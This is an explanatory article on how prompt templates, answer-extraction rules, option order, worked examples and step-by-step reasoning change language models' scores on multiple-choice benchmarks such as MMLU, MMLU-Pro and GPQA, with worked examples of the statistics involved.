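# How automatically optimised prompts change accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks, and what this means for measuring AI capability

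## What a multiple-choice score consists of

A multiple-choice knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions, each with a list of options, one of which the benchmark's makers have marked as correct. Researchers put the questions to a language model and report the share it gets right, which they call its accuracy. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between models. The model receives each question in a prompt that also contains instructions and sometimes solved examples. The same model can score differently on the same questions when this surrounding text changes. People at first wrote the text by hand, but programs called prompt optimisers, such as DSPy, now search for the instructions and examples that score best. They leave the model itself unchanged.

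### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA

The best-known benchmark of this kind is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Blind guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using real exam results where they had them and educated guesses where they did not.

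By the middle of 2024 the leading models scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, so the benchmark barely distinguished them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built a harder successor. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of the eight got right. They then added problems from science and mathematics collections and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, and 83% of them have ten options, so a random guess is right about one time in ten. The experts who reviewed the questions also found 350 from MMLU whose official answer was wrong, so a model that answered those correctly would lose marks.

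GPQA, by David Rein and colleagues, tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, again with four options per question. Most testers use only its "Diamond" subset, 198 of the 448 questions. These are the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The company's *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page gives human accuracy as 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access.

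The strongest models of late 2026 score well above those figures. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' runs of GPQA Diamond with 96.3%, and LLM Reference, a site that compiles scores from several testers, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% from an October run. Vals AI, another testing company, no longer runs the benchmark on new models, and the leaderboard on its *GPQA Diamond* page has not changed since September, when the top score was 95.45%. The best models have also passed 90% on MMLU. There is no comparable late-2026 figure for MMLU-Pro. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page is 89.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but the company dropped the test from its main index in January 2026 and has since retired it.

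Scores this high limit how much any prompt can raise accuracy. A model that scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond misses about seven questions, so a better prompt could add at most 3.7 points. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 53.79% on Vals AI's list, which leaves far more room for improvement.

### One question, from template to mark

A sample prompt in the MMLU paper contains this question: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The right answer is B, because the count includes both ends of the list.

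An evaluator puts the question to a model by inserting it into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every question in the benchmark. The template that Artificial Analysis uses for GPQA contains only an instruction, followed by the question and its four lettered options. The instruction is to answer the multiple-choice question and end the response with a line in a set form, such as "Answer: A". The model might then work out that 100 − 25 + 1 = 76 and end its reply with the line "Answer: B".

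A small program then turns that reply into a letter, a step known as answer extraction. Artificial Analysis' program searches for the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a letter, with or without bold or italic marks around them. If it finds several matches, it takes the last, because a model may correct itself partway through. Here it finds B, which matches the answer key, so the question earns one mark. Any other letter would earn zero. The arithmetic in the reply doesn't affect the mark, so a lucky guess earns full credit and sound reasoning followed by the wrong letter earns none.

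Now suppose the model does the same arithmetic but closes with "so the correct option is B." It knows exactly as much as before. What it scores depends on the extraction rule:

- Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, gives no points on GPQA Diamond to a reply that lacks the form "Answer: B". The mark is zero.
- Artificial Analysis has eight looser patterns to fall back on when the main one fails. One of them matches a letter followed by a full stop, so the program recovers the B and the mark is one.
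- Wang and colleagues try two patterns on MMLU-Pro replies, and neither fits this sentence. Their program then picks an option at random, which on a four-option question would be right one time in four.

Small differences in punctuation can matter as much. Vals AI publishes an extraction pattern that accepts the answer letter only inside parentheses. As published, it would match "The correct answer is (B)" but miss "The correct answer is B".

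Formatting errors have been common enough to distort published results. Epoch AI measured Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at 15% on GPQA Diamond and open-mistral-7b at 13%, all well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. It attributes the shortfall to badly formatted answers. This is plausible, since a model that guessed every time but formatted only three in five replies correctly would score 15%. These models are weak by present standards. A model that scores 96% can have lost at most 4% of the questions to formatting, so the problem has nearly disappeared among the current leaders.

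### Scoring without a written reply

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided the extraction problem when they tested GPT-3. They ended the prompt with "Answer:" and, instead of letting the model write, compared the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The most probable letter counted as the model's answer. For the list question, a model might give 30% to A, 45% to B, 10% to C and 5% to D, with the remaining 10% spread over all other possible continuations. Its answer would be B, which earns one mark. This method is called log-likelihood scoring because the software works with logarithms of the probabilities, which keeps them in the same order.

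Under this rule, a right answer cannot be marked wrong for its format, because one of the four letters always has the highest probability. This is true even when all four are improbable and the model would have written something else if allowed to answer freely. However, the model must choose a letter immediately, so it cannot work anything out first. The evaluator also needs access to the probabilities, which some companies' interfaces do not supply in the necessary form. The blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* describes an attempt to run GPQA on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's chat interface using the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing program. The attempt ended in an error message because the harness does not support log-likelihood scoring through that interface.

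*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of log-likelihood scoring. Symbol scoring, the version just described, compares the probabilities of the option letters. Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' contents ("75", "76" and so on). Cloze scoring leaves the list of options out of the prompt. The evaluator appends each candidate answer to the question in turn and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Hybrid and cloze scoring need a correction for length, because the probability of a long answer is a product of many factors below one and so tends to be lower than that of a short answer.

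The main table in the original MMLU paper already listed results from different scoring rules side by side, with GPT-3 at 43.9% and a smaller model, UnifiedQA, at 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 using the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. For UnifiedQA, they let the model write an answer and chose the option that shared the most text with it.

### The prompt and the score as formulas

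A prompt for a question x has up to three parts:

P(x) = I + E + x

Here I stands for the instructions, E for the demonstrations (solved example questions), and x for the question with its options. The plus sign joins the texts end to end. In the MMLU paper's prompt, I is a single line introducing multiple-choice questions about the subject, and E holds up to five solved questions from a set reserved for this purpose. In the Artificial Analysis template, E is empty.

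A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot, and one with several is few-shot. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, usually because I contains a request to think step by step or because the demonstrations in E show worked reasoning. Either kind of prompt can be used with or without chain of thought. For example, Vals AI prints a zero-shot and a few-shot prompt for GPQA, and both call for chain of thought.

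The score of a model M on n questions is then the mean of the marks:

S(M, P) = (1/n) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where mᵢ = 1 if g(M(P(xᵢ))) = yᵢ, and mᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The condition follows the steps of the worked example when read from the inside out. The template P turns question xᵢ into a prompt, the model M produces a reply, the extraction rule g turns the reply into a letter, and the evaluator compares that letter with the key yᵢ. Log-likelihood scoring replaces g(M(P(xᵢ))) with the option to which M assigns the highest probability after P(xᵢ).

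The formula gives a score only for M and P together, so there is no S(M), a score for the model by itself. Sending the bare question is also a choice of prompt, with I and E left empty. It is probably a poor one, because the prompt then doesn't specify the format that g requires. A phrase like "the model's MMLU score" is shorthand for the score of a model and a prompt together, under some extraction rule. A prompt optimiser varies I and E, which the shorthand leaves out, and doesn't change M.

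Scores can be hard to compare when testers do not report their settings. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran that version 16 times and averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Vals AI lists "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Latest" at 59.34%. Epoch AI believes that evaluation settings explain the gap between its figure and Anthropic's, but it could not say which ones, because testers often do not report their prompt or their temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's replies are). The prompt therefore cannot be assumed to account for all ten points. Wording, format, demonstrations and written reasoning each affect scores, but separating their effects takes controlled experiments.

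### Sampling error

Scores also vary for a duller reason, which is that a test contains only so many questions. Suppose a model gets 77% on 1,000 questions, and treat those as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0133, or 1.33 points

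A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is about 2.6 points, so the interval runs from 74.4% to 79.6%. If one drew many new samples of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the interval. For the same score of 77%, the interval is 0.7 points either way on MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 test questions, and 5.9 points either way on GPQA Diamond, which has 198. A one-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to two questions, which is weak evidence that one model knows more science than another.

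The right interval depends on what the score is for. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on the statistics of AI testing from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on exactly these questions, from generalised accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. The calculation above suits generalised accuracy. It gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty is that a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Repeated runs, such as Epoch AI's 16, reduce that uncertainty but not the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of questions. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

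Both intervals apply to a fixed prompt. All 1,000 questions used the same template, so the 2.6 points don't include any change in accuracy that a different template would cause.

In a comparison of two prompts on the same questions, only the questions whose result changes matter, so 2.6 points is the wrong margin of error. The churn is the number of these questions, counting changes in both directions. For example, a new prompt might raise the score from 77% to 80% on 1,000 questions. If it fixes 50 answers and spoils 20, the churn is 70 and the 95% interval around the three-point gain is about 1.6 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it fixes 165 and spoils 135, the churn is 300. The gain is still three points, but the interval widens to 3.4 points either way and includes zero.

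## How wording, format and option order move the score

Comparing two templates gives only one difference and one churn. Researchers measure how far a score depends on the template in general by giving the same model the same questions under a dozen templates, or several thousand, and looking at the spread. Prompt sensitivity is the amount by which a model's score changes between prompts that ask the same thing. Deciding whether two prompts ask the same thing is partly a judgement. Relabelling the options from A–D to 1–4 clearly leaves a question unchanged, but it is less clear whether misspelling half its words does. Studies with conflicting findings on how sensitive models are have often made different kinds of changes to the prompts.

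### Measures of sensitivity

The simplest measure is the range, the best score minus the worst, which can widen but never narrow as researchers try more prompts. *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, combined six sets of option labels, seven separators between options, six option orders and 13 phrasings of the instructions, each with and without demonstrations, for a total of 6,552 prompts per question. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the accuracy of one small model, OLMo, ranged from 1% to 99%.

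The 98-point range may well have arisen because the model nearly always picked the first option. One of the six option orders puts the correct answer first on every question, so such a model would score close to 100% with that order and close to zero with any order that always puts the correct answer elsewhere. The range also compares only the two most extreme prompts out of thousands, so it is a poor guide to how a model would score with a prompt an evaluator is likely to write.

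The standard deviation is the typical distance of a prompt's score from the average over all prompts. It uses every prompt's score, so one extreme result affects it less.

Neither measure shows whether the models would keep their order on a leaderboard. For that, researchers rank the models under each prompt and compute a rank correlation between the rankings. Spearman's version, for K models, is:

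ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_K²) / (K × (K² − 1))

Here d is the number of places a model moves between two prompts. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 6 × 2/60 = 0.8. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between models, so two practically tied models can lower it if a single question changes their order.

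All of these work on total scores. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study led from Meta, go down to the individual answers and split the variance of the marks into two parts. One part reflects question difficulty, since some questions are right or wrong whatever the prompt. The other reflects answers that change with the prompt. An invented example with four questions and four prompts shows the calculation (1 is a right answer, 0 a wrong one):

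| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Half of the 16 marks are ones, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difficulty part is the variance of the last column, the average squared distance from 0.5:

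(0.5² + 0² + 0² + 0.5²) / 4 = 0.125

The prompt part is the average variance within each row. A row with share p has variance p × (1 − p), which gives:

(0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125

The two parts always add up to the total, which is 0.25 here. Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the prompt part divided by the total, so the score here is one half.

If the third row is reversed, so that the model gets question 3 wrong under prompts 1 and 2 and right under prompts 3 and 4, every prompt scores 50%. The range falls from 50 points to zero and the standard deviation from 25 points to zero, but the brittleness score is still one half, because the share of correct answers in each row has not changed. A high brittleness score therefore means that individual answers are unstable, but the benchmark score may still be stable.

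### Damaged questions and reworded questions

Early measurements found that wording had a moderate effect on scores. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that the choice of prompt generally changed a model's MMLU score by 4 to 5 points, and by 10.98 at most. On MMLU-Pro, their own newer test, the change was usually about 2 points and at most 3.74, which they present as an advantage of that test.

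MMLU-Pro scores looked less steady in later work. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models on the benchmark with ten prompts. Accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points depending on the model, even after the researchers excluded one prompt that did unusually badly with every model. The prompts differed in more than wording. Some asked for step-by-step reasoning and others did not, and the excluded prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter.

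Brittlebench separates the kinds of change more cleanly. Romanou and colleagues took six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and altered the prompts in four ways:

- They damaged the words, with typos, stray spaces, split or merged words, or missing small words such as "of".
- They padded the prompt at both ends with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks.
- They added material, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
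- They had GPT-4o paraphrase the question.

The tests covered six open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families, plus Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The table gives results for one change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks, with no demonstrations in the prompt. The last four columns show changes in points.

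| Model | Baseline | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Paraphrase (new sentence structure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | −4.28 | −1.87 | −0.96 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | −9.32 | −0.77 | −4.01 | −5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | −7.54 | −4.64 | −0.35 | −0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41% | −7.49 | −6.65 | −1.04 | −0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48% | −9.32 | −21.61 | −14.78 | +1.78 |

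Typos lower every model's score at the default setting, which gives each word a 50% chance of containing one. Romanou and colleagues argue that the typos don't change what the questions mean. GPT-5, acting as a judge, found that the riskiest kinds of word damage had removed crucial information in only 5 of 2,400 sampled cases, and it agreed with three human experts 94% of the time. But typos can make a question harder to read even if it remains answerable. No evaluator would choose a template that misspells half the words, so these results mostly show how well a model handles careless typing. They are weak evidence that a published score depends on the evaluator's choice of wording.

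Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to scores. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.38 points, and none of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.18 points. Two Llama models gained 2 or 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardising its language, so human rewording could lower scores more.

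GPT-5 is the exception, losing between 4.55 and 5.66 points on each kind of paraphrase. But it lost about as much on nearly every other change, including 4.01 points for a persona, 4.07 for an emotional appeal, and 3.68 for extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by 0.19. Only the padding had almost no effect. A persona doesn't alter the question, so it is strange that adding one lowered the score nearly as much as rewriting the question did. Something in the set-up other than wording may have lowered all of these scores. The loss was also uneven across benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrase loss ran from 0.69 to 12.35 points. It would be rash to conclude from this one result that GPT-5 is ten times as sensitive to phrasing as Claude.

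Adding quotation marks to the prompts of the smallest Llama model lowered its accuracy by 21.61 points, the largest fall in the table and the source of the paper's headline figure of "~21%". Part of this fall is probably an answer-extraction problem, because the instructions require the answer letter inside a special tag and the scoring program reads nothing else. With demonstrations in the prompt, the same quotation marks lowered the model's accuracy to 10.67%. That is well below the guessing rate, like the scores that Epoch AI attributed to badly formatted answers.

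A single change to the prompts also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure excludes GPT-5 and Claude, and it counts any change in order, including a swap between two nearly tied models. Rank correlations are a better measure of how much the order changed. With six models, two separate swaps between neighbours give a correlation of 0.89. Without demonstrations, the correlations averaged 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.82 for typos, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with line breaks or quotation marks.

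Typos lowered accuracy far more than paraphrases did, but changed the models' ranking only slightly more. This is because typos lowered every open-weight model's score by a similar amount, 7 to 9 points, and a change that lowers all scores equally doesn't affect the ranking. Quotation marks, by contrast, lowered one model's score by 5 points and another's by 22.

### Prompt effects and random variation

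The prompt accounted for roughly half of the total variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. Taken at face value, this means many individual answers depend on surface details.

These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. Suppose the model in the invented table answered question 2 at random. It could easily produce the row 1, 1, 0, 0, and the calculation would attribute all of that variance to the prompts. Only repeated runs of the same prompt can separate random variation from the effect of the prompts. Romanou and colleagues give a fuller formula for repeated runs, which divides the variance into three parts: between questions, between prompts on the same question, and between runs of the same prompt. They assume the third part is negligible when a model's settings make its output nearly deterministic.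 They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which should keep that part small, but they could not measure it. The shares also depend on which changes are made to the prompts. A harsher set of typos would raise every brittleness score without any change in the models.

Nalbandyan and colleagues ran each model on the same prompt with five random seeds, at a temperature of 0.7, which allows a fair amount of randomness. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by only 2.32 points between seeds, but it chose the same option all five times on just 37.9% of questions. Even the largest model they tested, Llama-3.1-405B, did so on only 73.4%. Randomness alone can therefore make individual answers very unstable while overall accuracy barely changes. The main difference with prompts is that, across nearly all the models, changing the prompt could move accuracy by several points, while changing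 the seed hardly moved it.

### Option order and labels

Changing the order of the options is a purer test than changing the wording, because the text stays the same. Some small models strongly favour one position. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 open models on MMLU in 2024, using log-likelihood scoring. In one experiment they moved every correct answer to A, then to B, C and D in turn. Llama2-7b, which came last under the normal order with 41.8%, scored 66.4% when the answer was always A, which put it first, just ahead of a model almost five times its size. When the answer was always D, it scored 23.4%.

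Llama2-7b was the same model in both runs, and its score changed because it tended to choose option A. An ordinary answer key spreads the correct options over all four positions, so most of this bias cancels out. Llama2-7b's four scores average 39.1%, not far from its normal result.

Less drastic changes also rearranged the leaderboard. Alzahrani and colleagues report shifts of up to eight places after reordering the options, replacing their letters with rare symbols, or changing the scoring method. When they shuffled the options in three subjects, Yi-6b dropped from third to ninth. Small edits to the instructions, such as leaving out the name of the subject or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely changed the ranking.

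Newer models lean less but still change their answers. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options so that each one appeared once in every position. For the list question with options 75, 76, 22 and 23, the second version would start with 76 and end with 75. If a model picks 76 in all four versions, its answer is stable. If it picks anything else even once, the answer has flipped. They tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions:

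| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

A few MMLU questions do not work properly when their options are rotated, because an option such as "all of the above" makes little sense at the top of the list. Hanna and Feng counted 78 questions with such options, too few to explain flip rates above 20%.

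The flips need not favour any particular letter. To measure whether a model favoured some letters, Hanna and Feng computed the share of questions it got right when the correct answer was at each of A, B, C and D, then took the standard deviation of the four shares. On MMLU this was 0.42 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.02 for GPT-4.1 mini, although Claude Haiku flipped slightly more often. Its flips went in all directions and cancelled out, as in the reversed row of the invented table.

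More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate. When GPT-4.1 mini had to answer in its own words before a second step matched its reply to an option, its flip rate on MMLU fell by 7.6 points, but its accuracy barely changed, falling by 0.26 points. A method that reduces order effects may just be making the model consistently wrong on questions it used to get right some of the time.

Option order can determine how large the gap between two close models looks. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B beat Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU-Pro by 1 point (70.5% to 69.5%) with the correct answers in one position and by 12 points (75% to 63%) with them in another. Each test deliberately put every correct answer in the same position, so the uncertainty in a normal run is smaller than this 11-point difference suggests.

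Option labels can matter more than their order. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 questions from four benchmarks, using 26 set-ups that an ordinary evaluator might have chosen. In the plain formats, Gemma-4-31B came first under all six option orders when the options were labelled with letters, and Qwen3-14B came first under all six when they were labelled with digits. Order changed which model came first only in a third format, where the two models were within 27 questions of each other.

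Gemma's lower score with numbered options probably does not mean that it has less knowledge of science in that format. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from replies that the scoring program could not read, so the results don't show whether Gemma chose more wrong answers or the program failed to read more of its replies.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the prompt sensitivity researchers have attributed to models comes from the scoring method, and that it goes away when answers are read more flexibly.

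They tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B), plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they used 12 templates that differed in instruction wording, option labels and requested answer format. They scored the four open models both by log-likelihood and by having a second language model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each model's written reply matched the correct answer.

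The difference was large. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with log-likelihood scoring and half a point with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates, for the same four open models, rose as well:

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
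| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, so the steadiness does not depend on one particular judge. Three students also marked a sample of the replies by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

This is strong evidence against using log-likelihood scoring to measure prompt sensitivity, and it casts doubt on older results that relied on it, including those of Alzahrani and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about the way most evaluators now score models. In the multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues could not mark the same replies by both methods, because log-likelihood scoring uses no written reply. The experiment therefore can't show how much sensitivity would remain if a well-made program extracted letters from written replies. Their results on MATH,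 a set of free-response mathematics problems, suggest that little might remain. A careful program that recognises equivalent expressions gave a rank correlation of 0.96 on those problems, the same as the judge.

Parupudi found a similar pattern. In the standard set-up, the 12 models answered 75% of the questions correctly on average. The share they got right every time was 60% across all option orders, 40% across all formats, and 31% across written answers and log-likelihood scoring. The log-likelihood versions also left the options out of the prompt, which makes for a different and usually harder task, so some of the drop to 31% is not due to the scoring method.

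On plain rewording, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Romanou and colleagues used written replies and found that paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, which is roughly what Hua and colleagues would predict. The main exception is GPT-5's five-point drop, which comes from single runs with an unexplained pattern. The large losses in Brittlebench come mostly from damaging the text or padding the prompt, neither of which Hua and colleagues tested.

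Their own data conflict with their broader conclusion that templates have "minimal impact on the answer correctness". The students marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. Only 52% of the questions got the same mark every time, while the other 24 were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. Rigid scoring cannot be the cause, because people judged the written replies. Random sampling is also an unlikely cause, because the models always chose the most probable next word. With only 50 questions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 38% to 66%, but even at 66% a third of the questions would be unstable. On ARC-Challenge, which is much easier for Gemma-2, 86% of the questions got the same mark under every template.

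Hua and colleagues have shown that the choice of template can have almost no effect on an average score once the scoring can handle different forms of reply. Their result doesn't establish that the individual answers are stable, and many clearly aren't on hard questions, where a small model is often close to guessing.

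## What worked examples and step-by-step reasoning add

Demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning both raise scores, but unevenly. Demonstrations give the model information that rewording a prompt does not, and they add about two points on MMLU. A request to reason step by step gives the model room to work through the question. The gain from this ranges from almost nothing to nearly 40 points, depending mostly on whether the question needs a calculation.

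### What demonstrations contribute

A solved example can show a model what form the answer should take or what kind of question to expect. It can also contain a fact needed to answer the test question. Alzahrani and colleagues ran several experiments on MMLU that help distinguish these effects, using the same 11 open models as in their work on option order. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

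| Demonstrations in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| Trivial questions that any chatbot can answer (three sets) | 55.7% to 56.1% |
| Five questions from other subjects | 56.8% |
| Five questions from the same subject | 58.8% |
| The test question itself, with the right answer | 92.3% |
| The test question itself, with a wrong answer | 20.8% |

Examples made from trivial questions can teach a model little except the format, and they left accuracy slightly lower than using no examples. Real exam questions from other subjects did hardly better. Only questions from the same subject brought a clear gain, 2.2 points on average. In Alzahrani and colleagues' figures, off-subject examples moved models without chat training only about a quarter of the way from their zero-shot to their five-shot scores on average, although the paper describes this as about halfway.

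The two-point gain probably comes from the examples showing what questions in the subject look like, rather than from the facts they contain. Each moral scenarios question, for instance, requires verdicts on two separate situations, a format that is easier to follow after seeing one solved. The facts in the examples can cover very little of the test, since MMLU supplies five demonstrations per subject and professional law alone has 1,534 test questions.

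When the prompt contains an answer to the test question, models use it, even if it is wrong. Llama2-70b scored 68.8% with ordinary demonstrations, 99.1% when they included the test question with its right answer, and 21.5% when they included it with a wrong one. Any overlap between demonstrations and test questions would therefore make a score unreliable. Such overlap is a particular risk when a program picks the demonstrations.

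Alzahrani and colleagues also report that accuracy falls by 12 to 28 points when all five demonstrations have the same answer letter. Most of this fall arises because they ran the test on three difficult subjects but subtracted the results from scores on the whole of MMLU. On those three subjects, phi-2 scored 41.0% with ordinary demonstrations and between 36.7% and 41.7% with same-letter demonstrations. When both scores come from the same three subjects, the average fall across the 11 models is about 1.4 points, on only 300 questions.

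These experiments used log-likelihood scoring, which never produces an unreadable answer, so they could not show the full value of learning the format. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on written replies, which can be unreadable, and tested ten of the models both with and without demonstrations. When Qwen2-72B answered MMLU-Pro questions directly without demonstrations, the scoring program could not read 12.2% of its replies. With demonstrations, that share fell to 2.6% and accuracy rose from 44.3% to 51.6%. Better formatting probably accounts for much of the rise. On MMLU, where nearly all replies were readable, demonstrations raised the accuracy of the ten models' direct answers by 2.2 points on average, the same as in the log-likelihood experiments.

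A one-sentence instruction can also tell a model what answer format to use. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times under each prompt. Performance dropped when they removed the sentence specifying the answer format.

### Why reasoning helps with some questions

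A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If its reply has to start with the answer letter, it must finish all the work before producing that letter. Writing out its reasoning first lets it solve a long problem in short steps, because each intermediate result becomes part of the text it reads before producing the next piece.

Take this invented question: "A clinic orders 48 vials at $15 each. The supplier takes 10% off the price of the vials and adds $30 for delivery. How much does the clinic pay?" The options are (A) $648, (B) $675, (C) $678 and (D) $750. The working is:

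48 × 15 = 720

720 × 0.9 = 648

648 + 30 = 678

The answer is C. Each wrong option comes from a single mistake: A leaves out the delivery charge, B applies the discount to the delivery charge, and D leaves out the discount. A model that has to answer immediately must calculate 720 and 648 without writing them down. On GSM8K, a set of similar school word problems, Sprague and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy at 58.8% when it answered directly and 95.8% when it reasoned first.

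Some questions require only recall, such as "In which year did the European powers sign the Peace of Westphalia?", with the options (A) 1555, (B) 1598, (C) 1648 and (D) 1713. A model that has learned the date can give it immediately, and reasoning step by step will not supply the date to a model that hasn't learned it.

A model that can't directly recall the year of the Peace of Westphalia can sometimes work it out by writing down related facts. It may recall that the treaty ended the Thirty Years' War and that the war began in 1618, then add 30 to get 1648. This is one reason to expect step-by-step reasoning to produce a small gain on knowledge questions.

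Sprague and colleagues tested whether writing out reasoning helps models more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. They had models turn mathematics and logic problems into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The model then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it step by step. In another version, ordinary software ran the plan. On many of the datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan. Using software to run the plan usually gave even better results. In the vial question, then, the written steps probably help more with the arithmetic than with seeing that the discount comes before the delivery charge.

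### Where the gains on MMLU lie

Before running their own tests, Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without chain of thought from 110 earlier papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

The 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested themselves are now old, the strongest being GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With no demonstrations in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning raised the 14 models' accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on MMLU and 10.3 points on MMLU-Pro. To see which questions accounted for the gains, the researchers divided them by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

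The table shows the result for three models. The last two columns come from dividing each group's contribution to the total gain by its share of the questions, so they are approximate.

| Model and benchmark | Total gain (points) | Share of questions with "=" | Gain on questions with "=" | Gain on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 4.2 | 10.3% | 23 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MMLU | 3.2 | 10.7% | 21 | 1 |
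| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 1.9 | 10.6% | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 17.7 | 44.1% | 39 | 1 |
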